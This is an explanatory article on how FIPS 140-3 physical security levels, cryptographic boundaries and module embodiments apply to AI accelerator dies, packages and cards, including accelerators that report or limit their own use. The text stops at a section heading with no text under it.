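# FIPS 140-3 physical security levels for multiple-chip embedded modules, applied to AI accelerators

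## FIPS 140-3, its four levels and the AI accelerator package

FIPS 140-3 is the standard the US and Canadian governments use to evaluate products that perform cryptography. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2019 under the title *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*. It sorts products into four levels, based partly on physical security, which is how well a product resists someone who has physical possession of it and wants to extract its keys.

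AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, now hold keys of this kind, and buyers and regulators have reason to ask how hard those keys are to extract. How well the label "FIPS 140-3 Level 3" answers that question depends on which part of the product the laboratory examined and which of several ratings the number refers to.

### Modules, boundaries and secrets

FIPS 140-3 applies to cryptographic modules. It is based on an international standard whose newest edition is ISO/IEC (2025), though NIST still uses an older one. The newest edition defines a module as hardware, together with software or firmware, that implements security functions inside a cryptographic boundary. The vendor declares this boundary, which can enclose a whole server, a plug-in card, a chip, or a block of circuitry within a chip. The physical requirements apply only to what is inside the boundary,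 so a vendor can earn a high level for a small, well-protected part of a product while the rest has no certified protection.

The boundary contains the sensitive security parameters (SSPs). Some are secrets, such as private keys and passwords, whose disclosure causes harm. Others are public, such as the key a device uses to check signatures on its firmware. Anyone may read that key, but an attacker who replaces it with his own can make the device accept his firmware without learning any secret. ISO/IEC count both disclosure and substitution as a compromise.

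Zeroization means erasing SSPs so that nobody can recover them. How hard this is depends on where they are stored. A key in volatile memory is easy to overwrite, while a key that the manufacturer burned into one-time fuses needs another method, such as blowing the remaining fuses. At Level 1, an operator may carry out the erasure by hand. At the upper levels, the module has to do it automatically when it detects an intrusion.

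### Who writes the requirements and who checks them

The previous standard, FIPS 140-2, contained its own requirements. FIPS 140-3 mostly refers to two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests. According to the Federal Register notice (2019), the approach changed because companies now build and sell commercial cryptography worldwide as a commodity.

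According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), ISO/IEC 24759 repeats each requirement of ISO/IEC 19790 word for word as an assertion, a statement that must be true of the module at a given level. Under each assertion, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and then the steps the tester must take. For an assertion that a cover shows signs of tampering, for example, the vendor might supply drawings and samples, and the tester would try to lift the cover without leaving a mark.

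NIST can change the required evidence and tests through the SP 800-140 series of special publications. It also issues Implementation Guidance, a long and often revised document that settles how a requirement applies to a particular technology. People who work on hardware consult this guidance often because the ISO text was not written with every kind of chip in mind.

Physical security is one of the 11 areas that the requirements cover. The others are module specification, interfaces, roles and authentication, software and firmware security, operational environment, non-invasive security, SSP management, self-tests, life-cycle assurance, and mitigation of other attacks. Non-invasive attacks read secrets without opening the module, for example by measuring a chip's power consumption.

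The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run jointly, decides whether a module passes. The vendor hires an accredited independent laboratory to test the module and write a report, which the CMVP reviews before issuing a certificate. The certificate comes with a public security policy, in which the vendor states the module's boundary, its level in each area and its physical security mechanisms. This policy is usually the most informative document available to outsiders judging a vendor's claim.

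US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography to protect sensitive information, and Canada recommends the same to its departments. NIST regards unvalidated cryptography as no protection at all. The federal requirement gives validation certificates their commercial value. Certificates are also fairly scarce and slow to obtain. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026. Version 3.5 of the software library OpenSSL came out in April 2025, and the certificate for its cryptographic provider followed about 19 months later. By comparison, Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators roughly every year.

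### Four levels, and why a module has more than one

The cryptographic algorithms are the same at every level. What changes is the protection around them, and on the physical side the levels run roughly as follows:

1. Level 1 requires production-grade components and no physical protection beyond that.
2. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, so that an intrusion leaves a visible and lasting mark on a coating, an enclosure or a seal.
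3. Level 3 calls for a coating or enclosure so strong that forcing it will probably wreck the module, and for zeroization when someone opens a cover or door.
4. Level 4 calls for a tamper-detection envelope that senses penetration from any side and triggers zeroization at once, along with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature.

A laboratory rates each of the 11 areas separately. The overall level on the certificate is the lowest of these ratings, excluding areas that do not apply to the module. The physical level is the rating for physical security alone, and it can be higher than the overall level.

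NIST's *Certificate #5030*, for example, covers a single-chip Apple key-storage module whose name ends in "SL2/PHY3", Apple's shorthand for security level 2, physical level 3. The certificate gives an overall level of 2 and lists the exceptions: physical security is at Level 3, and operational environment, non-invasive security and mitigation of other attacks are not applicable. The remaining seven areas are at the default, Level 2, so the overall level, which is the lowest of the area levels, is 2. A buyer who looked only at the overall level would underrate the chip's resistance to physical attack.

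Readers can also overestimate what a certificate covers. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) pages list the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, with an overall level of 1, an embodiment of "multiple-chip standalone", and physical security marked not applicable. The embodiment is the physical form that the vendor declares. Here it describes the type of computer the library runs on, which no laboratory physically attacked. An accelerator vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a FIPS 140-3 certificate for the cryptographic library in its driver, but the certificate would not show whether the hardware resists drilling.

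Both certificates also mark non-invasive security as not applicable, although NIST described the non-invasive requirements as the one major change in FIPS 140-3. A physical security level, even a high one, is not assurance against power measurement.

### The standards in late 2026

Anyone who cites a level needs to know whether a FIPS 140-2 certificate still counts. In 2020 NIST stated on its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page that these certificates would be accepted through September 22, 2026. It later gave September 21 as the last day on which agencies could use FIPS 140-2 modules for new systems. The certificates were to move to the Historical List after that date, and Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, reported that the move took effect that day.

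The CMVP's description, on a page that NIST reviewed on November 20, 2026, still gives a figure of more than 1,000 active modules, while Hurst found 854 FIPS 140-3 records two weeks later. The most likely explanation is that nobody updated the sentence, or that it counts modules where Hurst counted certificates. The status line on an individual certificate shows whether that module is active. Historical status does not mean that a module has been found insecure, and agencies may keep using it in existing applications. But a FIPS 140-2 certificate will be out of date for a new accelerator offered in 2027.

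The other question is which edition of the ISO/IEC standards applies. For ISO and IEC, a third edition of ISO/IEC 19790 replaced the 2012 edition in February 2025. ISO/IEC (2025) issued a matching edition of the test standard, ISO/IEC 24759, on February 26. The testing laboratory atsec wrote in *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025* that the validation community had been eagerly awaiting this moment. INCITS (2025), a US committee for information technology standards, published an identical American version in October 2025.

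None of this binds the CMVP. FIPS 140-3 names the 2012 and 2017 editions, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* page still named them in April 2026. The change log in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, which runs to November 20, 2026, records no change of edition. As far as NIST's public pages show, a certificate issued in late 2026 attests that a module meets the 2012 requirements.

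The difference could eventually matter. The foreword to the 2025 edition lists new requirements, the removal of redundant ones, and a new annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation. The guidance changes faster than the standard. Since September 2025, NIST has added entries on reusing evidence from physical tests and on environmental testing, both relevant to hardware vendors.

ISO and IEC sell the text under a personal license, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* page tells readers that "each individual must have one!" NIST had given away a little over 150 copies by April 2026. People without a copy work from section 4.5 of FIPS 140-2, which is free, together with the guidance and published security policies. The old text is a fair guide to physical security because NIST states that the major changes were confined to non-invasive attacks, but it is not a sufficient basis for taking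 a product to a laboratory.

### What an accelerator package is

The compute die in a data-center accelerator is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The largest are about 800 square millimeters, close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and several recent designs put two or more dies side by side. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit around the compute die. Each stack is made of thin memory dies, one on top of another, with vertical connections through the silicon.

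The dies and HBM stacks sit on an interposer, a thin layer, often made of silicon, with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. The wiring must be fine because each HBM stack has 1,024 data lines, or 2,048 in the newest generation. Below the interposer is the substrate, a stiffer layer that spreads the connections out to an array of solder balls. Some manufacturers cover the top with a metal lid, while others leave the silicon bare inside a stiffening ring so that the cooling plate can press directly against it. The whole assembly is sold as one component, called the accelerator package.

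The package is soldered to a board, which may be a card for a standard server slot or a module that bolts flat onto a larger carrier. The board also has voltage regulators and connectors, usually a flash chip that stores firmware, and often a small management processor.

Traffic between the compute die and its HBM stays within the package, so an attacker must get through a lid, the silicon or the substrate to reach those wires. The power supply, the firmware flash and the link to the host computer are on the board, where a technician can reach them with a probe.

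### The keys, and the holder who wants them

The most valuable secrets are usually stored on the compute die. A device identity key is unique to one chip. At the factory, the manufacturer installs the key, or a secret from which the chip derives it, and issues a signed certificate for the public half. An attestation key signs reports about the device's condition. ISO/IEC describe attestation as a way for someone outside a module's boundary to securely verify the module's identity and characteristics. The report may contain hashes of the firmware, configuration settings and fuse values.

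Session keys are short-lived keys that encrypt the data and commands passing between the host and the accelerator during one connection. Many devices establish them through a protocol called SPDM, for which NIST added guidance in April 2026. A stolen session key exposes one session, but a stolen attestation key is far worse because the thief can sign false reports until somebody notices and revokes the key. The standard treats model weights in the HBM as ordinary data, regardless of their value to the customer.

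A governed accelerator has a mechanism to report or limit its own use. It might run only with a current license, or send a regulator signed records of how much it has computed. Its holder may want to evade these controls. If he extracts the attestation key, he can make an ordinary computer pass for a compliant accelerator while he uses the real one as he likes.

A governed AI accelerator is an unusual application of FIPS 140-3 because the administrator is the attacker. Usually, a bank or an agency buys a validated module to protect its own keys from thieves or crooked employees. The buyer inspects the seals, follows the security policy and raises the alarm if something looks wrong. ISO/IEC warn that controls are "only as effective as the administration of appropriate security policies and procedures" where the module operates. Tamper evidence therefore gives little protection if the administrator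 of a governed accelerator is the only one who inspects the seals.

Unlike a burglar, the holder can also work for months in a private laboratory, and if he owns thousands of units, he can ruin a few dozen while he learns. NIST's summary of ISO/IEC 19790 lists the settings the standard covers, from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. A governed accelerator may well be in a guarded facility, but the guards work for the holder, so it seems safer to treat the location as unprotected.

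Zeroization keeps the keys from whoever holds the accelerator, but the holder still has the silicon. Unless the designers have made the arithmetic depend on the keys, a die that has erased its keys may go on computing without reporting. A physical security level measures how well a module protects what is inside its boundary, and an accelerator's vendor could draw that boundary around part of the die, the whole package or the entire board.

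## Deciding what the module is: die, package or board

Before a laboratory can start, the vendor has to declare a cryptographic boundary and an embodiment. The boundary largely determines the embodiment, which depends on how many chips the boundary encloses and what surrounds them. The laboratory checks both declarations, and the CMVP can still object when it reviews the report. Correcting a declaration at that stage is expensive because much of the physical testing depends on the boundary and embodiment.

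Validation announcements often don't specify the module's boundary. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, by Corsec, the consultancy that worked on the project, reports that the H100 reached Level 2 under certificate #5446 and refers readers to NIST's site for the security policy. "H100" can mean a die, a package or a card, and a Level 2 rating would cover different hardware in each case.

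### The three embodiments

FIPS 140-2 describes three physical forms, which ISO/IEC 19790 took over:

- A single-chip module is one integrated circuit. It may work alone or sit inside a product that gives it no physical protection. The chip in a smart card is the usual example.
- A multiple-chip embedded module consists of two or more connected chips inside a product that may give them no physical protection. Adapters and expansion boards are the standard's examples.
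- A multiple-chip standalone module consists of two or more connected chips in an enclosure that protects all of them, such as an encrypting router or a secure radio.

An embedded module needs its own physical protection because its vendor cannot rely on the surrounding product to provide it. This applies to an accelerator card even when it sits in a locked rack. A vendor could instead declare the whole server as the module, with the case as its protective enclosure, which would make it a multiple-chip standalone module. This would suit a server maker better than a chip company that sells cards to many server makers.

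The module's embodiment determines which physical requirements apply. The requirements differ most at Level 4, where a single chip can rely on a hard coating that resists removal but a multiple-chip module needs a tamper-detection envelope.

Similar products can receive different embodiment labels. Intel builds a security engine called CSME into the chipsets that accompany its processors. Intel (2023) classed one version as a multiple-chip standalone module under FIPS 140-2. Under FIPS 140-3, NIST lists the version in the Alder Point chipset as "Single Chip", and Intel describes it as operating in a single-chip environment. Both are firmware-hybrid modules, whose boundary includes a piece of hardware and the firmware that drives it. The versions and standards differ, so both labels may be correct, but a reader who knew only the labels would picture two quite different objects.

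### A security block inside a larger die

A vendor can also validate a single block of a die as its own module. NIST calls such a block a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem and gives the rules for validating it in section 2.3.B of the Implementation Guidance. The block may be a hard core, whose transistor layout is fixed, or a soft core, which is design code that each chipmaker turns into circuitry on its own chip. The module includes any firmware the block needs.

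For example, Apple (2024) declares the embodiment of its Secure Key Store as "SingleChip" in the module's security policy and adds the characteristic "SubChip". The boundary encloses a random number generator, an AES encryption engine, an accelerator for public-key operations, volatile memory for SSPs in use and flash memory for one encrypted key. Apple excludes no components.

The policy's block diagram has two outlines. The inner one is the cryptographic boundary, which encloses the parts just listed and governs the interfaces and the handling of keys. The outer one is the physical perimeter, which Apple illustrates with photographs of whole processors. The perimeter matters for physical security because an attacker can reach the block only through the chip that contains it, and the laboratory also drills from the outside.

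As a result, the same block can have different physical levels in different chips. A second Apple (2024) policy covers the Secure Key Store in older iPhone and iPad processors and in several watch processors. The hardware version, firmware version and list of enclosed parts match those in the first policy. Yet Apple claims physical Level 2 for these chips and Level 3 for the A13, A14 and A15. The difference must come from the chips' packaging or from how much testing Apple chose to pay for.

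An accelerator company may license its security block from a supplier. Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating FIPS 140-3* describes how suppliers typically put such a block on a test chip or on an FPGA board, which carries a chip with reprogrammable circuitry, so that a laboratory can test it. The resulting certificate is good evidence about the block's cryptography but no evidence about the lid and substrate of an accelerator built after the tests. The CMVP has a procedure for moving a validated block to a new chip, listed as "Port Sub Chip" in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), so a supplier's certificate can shorten the accelerator's own validation but not replace it.

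Choosing a boundary is also difficult because an accelerator's cryptography is rarely all in one place. The security processor may hold the identity and attestation keys while a separate engine near the host interface encrypts bulk traffic. If that engine lies outside the boundary, the session keys it needs leave the module every time it receives them, and the vendor has to satisfy the rules for output of SSPs. In February 2026 NIST amended section 2.3.B so that several sub-chip subsystems can share a certificate, provided they meet its general conditions for modules on the same certificate. The amendment suits an accelerator with scattered engines rather well.

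NIST's *IUT list* (2026), which names modules that laboratories have for testing, shows how finely vendors already divide their silicon into modules. Google has five entries dated February 25, 2026, including an inline encryption engine, a combined cryptography and compression engine, and a random number generator. The names suggest that the five are blocks of one chip rather than separate products. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has separate entries for iLO 7, its server management controller, and for the "iLO 7 secure enclave". These appear to use a wide and a narrow boundary for the same product.

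Nvidia may be drawing a narrow module boundary in its Vera processor. sec-certs' *NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module* (2026), a page on a site that tracks validation records, shows that the module entered the CMVP's queue in August and was still in review in early November. Nvidia uses "PSC" for a platform security controller, one part of a processor. The name is only a hint, and the boundary will be clear when the security policy comes out.

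### Three boundaries for one accelerator

The table sets out the three candidates for a typical accelerator card. Actual designs vary, particularly in where they store keys and firmware.

| | On-die security processor | Whole package | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Small processor, boot code, cryptographic engines, random number generator, working memory, key storage | Compute dies, HBM stacks, interposer, substrate, lid or stiffening ring | The package, voltage regulators, firmware flash, management processor, circuit board |
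| Connections that cross | On-chip buses, mailboxes, clocks, reset, supply lines, debug access | Host link, links to other accelerators, flash and management buses, supply lines, test pins | Host connector, links to other accelerators, power cable |
| Candidates for exclusion | Usually none | HBM, capacitors | HBM, indicator lights, some connectors, possibly regulators |
| Embodiment | Single-chip, sub-chip | Unsettled; multiple-chip embedded is the safer declaration | Multiple-chip embedded |

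The vendor has to assign every connection that crosses the boundary to one or more interface types: data input, data output, control input, control output, status output and power. According to Nvidia's product brief (2023), the H100 PCIe card's connections include NVLink, which joins one GPU to another, and a 16-pin auxiliary power connector. The power connector also has sense lines that signal how much power the supply can deliver, so the vendor must account for a control signal as well as power.

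A package has far more connections than a card, since thousands of solder balls link it to the board. Most carry power or ground. The rest include the bus to the firmware flash and the factory test pins. If the module is the package rather than the whole card, these connections cross its boundary, and the vendor must show that nobody can read keys through a test pin in a finished product.

An on-die security processor shares its silicon with other circuits. A mailbox, a small shared memory for passing requests, may be the only route for commands. But the processor usually shares clocks and supply lines with the rest of the die, and it may run its code from memory outside the boundary. In Apple's chips, the secure operating system occupies a dedicated region of the device's main memory, while the volatile memory for SSPs in use is inside the module. An accelerator vendor could similarly keep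 the security processor's operating system in HBM and the SSPs in use in memory inside the security block.

#### What a vendor may exclude

A vendor may exempt a component inside the boundary from the requirements if the component does not affect security. The vendor has to list the component and explain why it cannot compromise the module, even if it breaks or someone misuses it. The test requirements for FIPS 140-2 gave examples of acceptable reasons, such as that the component handles no secret keys, plaintext data or other information that would help an attacker, or that it has no connection through which such information could leak.

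An indicator light is easy to exclude, but HBM is harder. If the accelerator does not encrypt its memory, the HBM holds customers' data as plaintext, so the vendor cannot use the first reason to exclude it. Storing session keys there, even briefly, would make exclusion even harder. A vendor that wants to exclude the HBM would do best to encrypt everything written to it, or at least to show that no SSP ever reaches it and that corrupted memory cannot alter what the security processor does.

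The memory may also be tied to attestation. Nvidia warned customers that repairing the HBM in its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, can make attestation fail. The repair permanently disables a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, which changes the hardware measurements that attestation verifies. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognize the new values as legitimate. Nvidia states that these failures are not a security vulnerability, and its advisory does not suggest that the HBM exposes keys. But a vendor of such a GPU would have to explain this link before describing the memory's configuration as irrelevant to the module's security functions.

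Excluding the voltage regulators as well may save a vendor little work, even though they look like plain electrical parts. Attackers can use brief drops in supply voltage to make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature, and a regulator that responds to commands from outside the card could cause such a drop. To exclude that regulator, the vendor would have to show that the package withstands or detects the drop.

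### Is a package of several dies one chip?

The definitions classify modules by the number of chips, and they date from a time when a chip normally meant one die in one package. An accelerator package may have two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. It contains dozens of chips if every memory die is counted, but only one if a chip is whatever gets soldered to the board as a single part.

A package with several dies can reasonably be called one chip. The manufacturer sells it as a single component with a single part number, and nobody can remove a die without destroying much of the assembly. Almost everyone, including engineers, already calls a flash memory package with several stacked dies a "flash chip".

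The case for calling the package several chips is stronger. The multiple-chip definition describes two or more interconnected integrated circuits, and other companies make and test the HBM stacks before the package is assembled. The physical risk is also different. In a single die, signals travel through layers of metal a few micrometers thick in total, and an attacker needs specialized equipment to reach them. In a package, signals between dies also cross an interposer. Its wires are still very fine, but they lie outside any one die, and an attacker can look for a route to them after removing the lid or grinding through the substrate. The multiple-chip requirements exist to protect connections between chips, and a package has thousands of these connections.

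NIST's log of changes to the guidance from July 2023 to November 2026 has no entry on chiplets (small dies combined in one package) or multi-die packages. Other parts of the industry have begun to treat the package as a unit. Secure-IC, a security technology company, offers a protection profile for systems-in-package built from chiplets. A protection profile is a set of security requirements for a class of products, normally used under the Common Criteria, a separate certification scheme. The CMVP does not have to follow Secure-IC's profile.

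Existing certificates show that a security block can be declared single-chip even when its package contains other dies. The configurations that NIST lists for Intel's Alder Point module include an Alder Lake M processor, which Intel sells as one package with the processor on one die and the chipset on another, yet the module's embodiment is "Single Chip". Apple also declares the Secure Key Store in its watch processors as single-chip, although those processors are systems-in-package that combine many components in one sealed block.

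These examples provide much less evidence about a boundary that encloses several dies. The Intel engine is in the chipset die, and Apple's key store is mostly or entirely in the main processor die. But Apple's list of enclosed parts includes flash memory, which manufacturers do not normally put on a logic die as advanced as the A15. If that flash is on separate silicon, Apple has already obtained a single-chip certificate for a module that spans two dies. That is an inference from manufacturing practice, though, and a weak basis for designing an accelerator.

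Several modules now under test could provide better precedents. The most relevant on NIST's list of November 28, 2026 is the Axiado AX3085, a security and management processor for servers that the vendor calls a "System-In-Package". The AX3005 has the same entry date, April 18, but its name doesn't include that phrase. If both receive certificates, their security policies will show whether the packaging changed the embodiment. Intel has entries for its Arrow Lake, Lunar Lake and Panther Lake processors, all of which it assembles from multiple dies. AMD has an entry for Versal, a family that includes some devices with HBM beside the logic on an interposer, much like an accelerator. NIST's list gives neither boundaries nor embodiments, and the CMVP notes that it has no detailed information about modules at this stage.

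Until a clear precedent appears, vendors should classify the module by what its boundary encloses. If the boundary lies within one die, the vendor can declare a single-chip module with the sub-chip characteristic. If it includes a second compute die or the HBM, the vendor should plan for a multiple-chip embedded module. A vendor that wants the single-chip label for a whole package should have its laboratory send the CMVP a formal request for guidance before the design is final. A vendor that guesses wrong could discover after testing that it needed a tamper-detection envelope that won't fit in the package.

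A vendor that takes the sub-chip route still has to say where the outer physical perimeter is. In a multi-die package, it could be the surface of one die or the outside of the package. An attacker who lifts the lid has broken through the package but has not yet touched the die. In a design with two compute dies, the security processor may be on one die and have to send a session key to an encryption engine on the other. The key leaves the module if the perimeter is the surface of one die, but stays inside if the perimeter is the package.

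### What a narrow boundary leaves out

Most accelerator vendors will have good reasons to choose the security processor as the module. It is small and changes less between generations than the rest of the product. The vendor need not enclose a component that gives off many hundreds of watts, and can sell the same certified block in several products. Drawing the boundary at the card adds testing, because NIST does not let vendors claim physical security equivalence between modules with different cryptographic boundaries. A vendor that mounts the same package on a slot-in card and a flat server module, and declares each board as a module, would have to support the physical security claims for each board separately.

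A narrow boundary around the on-die security processor is also a legitimate engineering choice. If the keys never leave that block, it is better to protect it well than to protect the whole card badly. But the claim then doesn't cover three parts of the product that matter to an attacker.

The first is the firmware flash, which an attacker can read, copy or replace with another chip. A sound security processor checks the signature on whatever it loads, so attackers cannot simply install their own firmware. They may still be able to restore an old signed version with a known flaw, unless the processor records the lowest version it will accept. The certificate covers the checking mechanism if it is inside the boundary, but nobody has tested how hard it is to reach the flash.

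Power delivery is also outside the module. The testing laboratory may test how the module responds to abnormal voltage at its inputs, but the regulators and their control bus have no certified protection. Whoever holds the accelerator can remove a regulator, power the die from laboratory equipment, and try as many times as they like to drop the voltage at the right moment.

The last is the memory and most of the compute die. Counters that record how much work an accelerator has done may be here, in which case the protected key would sign whatever numbers reached it. Model weights are here too, and a wider boundary would not necessarily protect them because they are not SSPs. A vendor could validate the whole package, exclude the HBM and truthfully claim a physical security level. Even if the HBM were included, the standard's zeroization rules apply to SSPs, so a module could detect an intrusion,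 erase its keys and leave the weights in memory.

A vendor can close part of this gap by encrypting the HBM with a key that stays inside the boundary. That key is an SSP, and erasing it makes the stored weights unreadable. The buyer should then check that the security policy names the memory encryption key and the event that erases it.

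## Physical requirements for multiple-chip embedded modules, level by level

A vendor that declares an accelerator card or a whole package as a multiple-chip embedded module must meet the physical requirements in the table below. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The table draws on section 4.5 of FIPS 140-2 and on two summaries of the FIPS 140-3 rules, one by atsec (2019) and one in AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer for companies that build AMD's programmable chips into their products.

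| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Production-grade | Production-grade | Production-grade | Production-grade |
| Coating or enclosure | Production-grade, if present | Opaque and tamper-evident | Hard coating or strong enclosure | Potting or strong enclosure, inside a tamper-detection envelope |
| Covers and doors | None | Seals or pick-resistant locks | Zeroization on opening | Zeroization on opening |
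| Seals, where used | None | Tamper-evident | Tamper-evident and uniquely identified | Tamper-evident and uniquely identified |
| Openings | None | No view of the interior | No direct probing | No direct probing |
| Temperature and voltage | None | None | EFP or EFT | EFP |
| Induced faults | None | None | None | Protection required |
| Zeroization | Operator may do it by hand | Module does it and signals completion | Also automatic when someone opens a cover | Also automatic when someone breaches the envelope |

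Physical security requirements increase most from Level 2 to Level 3. atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020) counts 18 assertions on physical security at Level 1, 32 at Level 2, 62 at Level 3 and 76 at Level 4. Test steps rise from 27 at Level 2 to 68 at Level 3. These totals appear to cover all three embodiments, so no single module is subject to every test, but they roughly indicate the extra work.

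### Levels 1 and 2: sound parts and visible damage

Production-grade parts are ordinary commercial components with standard passivation, a thin sealing layer on the surface of a chip. The requirement protects against moisture and wear rather than attackers. A normal commercial accelerator should pass unchanged, but a prototype with unsealed chips would fail.

The opacity requirement, which starts at Level 2, hinders an attacker who wants to study the module before opening it. Someone who can see the part numbers and wiring knows where to drill and which memory chip to remove. A module fails if the tester can make out its internal construction through the coating or a vent. According to AMD, FIPS 140-3 allows the material to be opaque or translucent in visible light, so a frosted coating can pass if it hides the detail.

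The opacity rule covers only visible light, so it does not protect against infrared imaging. This matters for accelerators that leave the back of the die bare for cooling. Silicon transmits part of the infrared spectrum, so an attacker with an infrared microscope can image the die's circuits from behind, especially after thinning the silicon.

Tamper evidence is meant to reveal when an attacker has opened the module, copied a key or installed a probe, and returned the module to its unsuspecting owner. A module fails if someone can lift a cover, seal or coating and put it back without leaving a visible, lasting mark. For example, a label that comes off cleanly after a minute under a heat gun would fail.

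A Level 2 module must show evidence of intrusion but doesn't have to resist it. If an attacker who doesn't mind leaving marks breaks it open and reads the keys, the module still complies. Level 2 therefore adds little to Level 1 for a governed accelerator, because the holder is the one who inspects the seals.

### Level 3: strength, and a response at the covers

The hard coating or strong enclosure is meant to stop an attacker who doesn't mind leaving damage but needs the module to keep working. FIPS 140-2 requires that an attempt to remove or penetrate it will probably cause serious damage, which the standard defines as the module no longer functioning. A module fails if the tester can cut, peel or pry through to the circuitry and the module still works.

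This criterion protects keys in volatile memory better than keys the manufacturer burned into fuses on the die. Destroying the module usually destroys a key in volatile memory, but a key in fuses can survive. An attacker could remove the die from the broken module and try to read the fuses under a microscope. A holder with thousands of accelerators might well find that worth doing.

The coating must also keep its strength over the module's intended temperature range for operation, storage and distribution, according to *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), NIST's supplement to the ISO tests. The vendor states this range in the security policy, and the tester checks hardness at both ends of it. An epoxy that resists a scalpel at room temperature but softens at the temperature of an accelerator under load would fail.

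Tamper response at covers and doors stops the simplest attack, which is to undo the screws. When someone opens a cover, the module must immediately erase its unprotected SSPs. The module fails if the tester can open the cover without triggering the response, or if the response stops working when the power is off while the keys are still inside. FIPS 140-2 requires the circuitry to remain operational as long as the module contains plaintext keys, so a module that keeps such keys while unplugged needs a battery or another energy source.

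A module without covers or doors doesn't need this response, so a vendor can reach Level 3 without an active tamper response by encasing the circuitry in hard potting. Two Level 3 products may therefore behave quite differently when someone drills into them, and a buyer has to read the security policy to find out whether a product has an active response.

An attacker can slide a thin probe through an enclosure's ventilation slots without touching the cover. As an example of how to prevent this, FIPS 140-2 describes a vent with at least one 90-degree bend or a substantial obstruction. A straight path from the outside to a live circuit would fail, which is a problem for air-cooled cards because they rely on straight airflow paths.

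Any seal on the module needs its own identifier, such as a serial number. Otherwise, an attacker could destroy a seal and apply an identical one from the same supplier. The identifier helps only if someone records it at installation and checks it later.

The maker of the compute die can't meet all of these requirements alone. AMD tells its customers that the company building the finished product provides the coatings and enclosures and is therefore responsible for the requirements that depend on them. An accelerator company that sells both the package and the card can keep this work in-house. If it sells packages to board makers, it has to decide whether it or the board maker will seek the Level 3 certificate.

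### Level 4: detection on every side, and induced faults

At Level 3, an attacker can avoid a switch under the cover by drilling through the wall next to it. The tamper-detection envelope prevents this. FIPS 140-2's examples include a flexible printed circuit with a winding pattern of conductors and a package wound with wire. If a drill cuts a conductor, the electrical signal changes and the response circuitry erases the keys.

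The envelope must detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding and dissolving to the extent that they would give access to plaintext keys. It doesn't have to detect a scratch on the outside. The module fails if the tester can make a hole that reaches the keys without the circuitry detecting it. An embedded module's envelope must also cover the side that faces the host product, because the product's own case doesn't count toward meeting the standard.

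Fault induction means disturbing a chip at a chosen moment so that it makes a mistake the attacker can exploit, such as accepting a bad firmware signature or producing a faulty signature from which the attacker can calculate the private key. The attacker may briefly drop the supply voltage, disturb the clock, or fire a laser or an electromagnetic pulse at the die. A Level 4 module would fail testing if the tester could cause either mistake using a method the module is supposed to protect against.

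Environmental failure protection (EFP) circuits are not enough to protect against induced faults. They detect supply voltages and temperatures outside the normal range, but a very brief voltage dip may end before they respond, and a laser can cause a fault without changing either value. FIPS 140-3 requires dedicated protection against induced faults only at Level 4. A Level 3 rating is therefore weak evidence that a module resists voltage glitching, which is one of the cheaper attacks for someone who owns the hardware.

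### Temperature and voltage: EFP, EFT and guidance 7.4.A

An attacker can also push a module outside its normal operating conditions and keep it there. Cold makes some volatile memory hold its contents longer after power goes off, which gives the attacker time to read it. An unusual voltage might disable the erasing circuitry while leaving the stored keys intact.

With EFP, circuits in the module continuously measure temperature and voltage. If either leaves the normal operating range, the module must shut down or immediately zeroize all unprotected SSPs. With EFT, the vendor relies on tests instead of dedicated circuits. According to Schaffer, the module passes if it continues to operate normally, shuts down or zeroizes. It fails if it keeps running in a damaged state and, for instance, releases a key or skips authentication.

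At Level 3, the vendor can choose either EFP or EFT separately for voltage and temperature. At Level 4, the module needs EFP for both.

FIPS 140-2 set the EFT temperature range at −100 °C to +200 °C. Under FIPS 140-3, the tester starts within the module's normal operating range and cools it until it shuts down or zeroizes, then heats it until it shuts down, zeroizes or enters an error state. If a module shuts down at −20 °C, the tester need not cool it further.

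Testing needs a different stopping point if the module never switches itself off. Schaffer refers testers to a temperature range in assertion AS07.82 of the ISO/IEC test standard but does not repeat the figures. They may well be the old limits, since the rest of the scheme is similar, but a vendor should confirm them in a purchased copy of the standard before planning a test.

The standard accepts both shutdown and zeroization, but they give very different protection. A module that shuts down still has any keys in its nonvolatile memory, and the attacker can warm it up and try again. The security policy has to state which response the module uses and the temperature range it met. Zeroization is the stronger choice for a governed accelerator, whose holder has unlimited attempts, although a false alarm would then disable an expensive product.

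NIST added entry 7.4.A, "Environmental Testing," to the Implementation Guidance on November 20, 2026. Its announcement gives the title without a summary. NIST numbers its guidance after the clauses of ISO/IEC 19790 with the leading 7 removed, so the entry belongs to clause 7.7.4, which covers both EFP and EFT. Vendors should read the entry before choosing between the two, and those that chose earlier in 2026 should check their choice again.

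A separate rule affects the module's random number generator at every physical level. In April 2026, NIST strongly recommended that vendors evaluate physical noise sources, the circuits that supply randomness for new keys, under several operating conditions. It will require this after December 31, 2026. If heat or low voltage makes a noise source's output predictable, an attacker may guess the keys without opening the module.

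### When the module must erase its SSPs, and how fast

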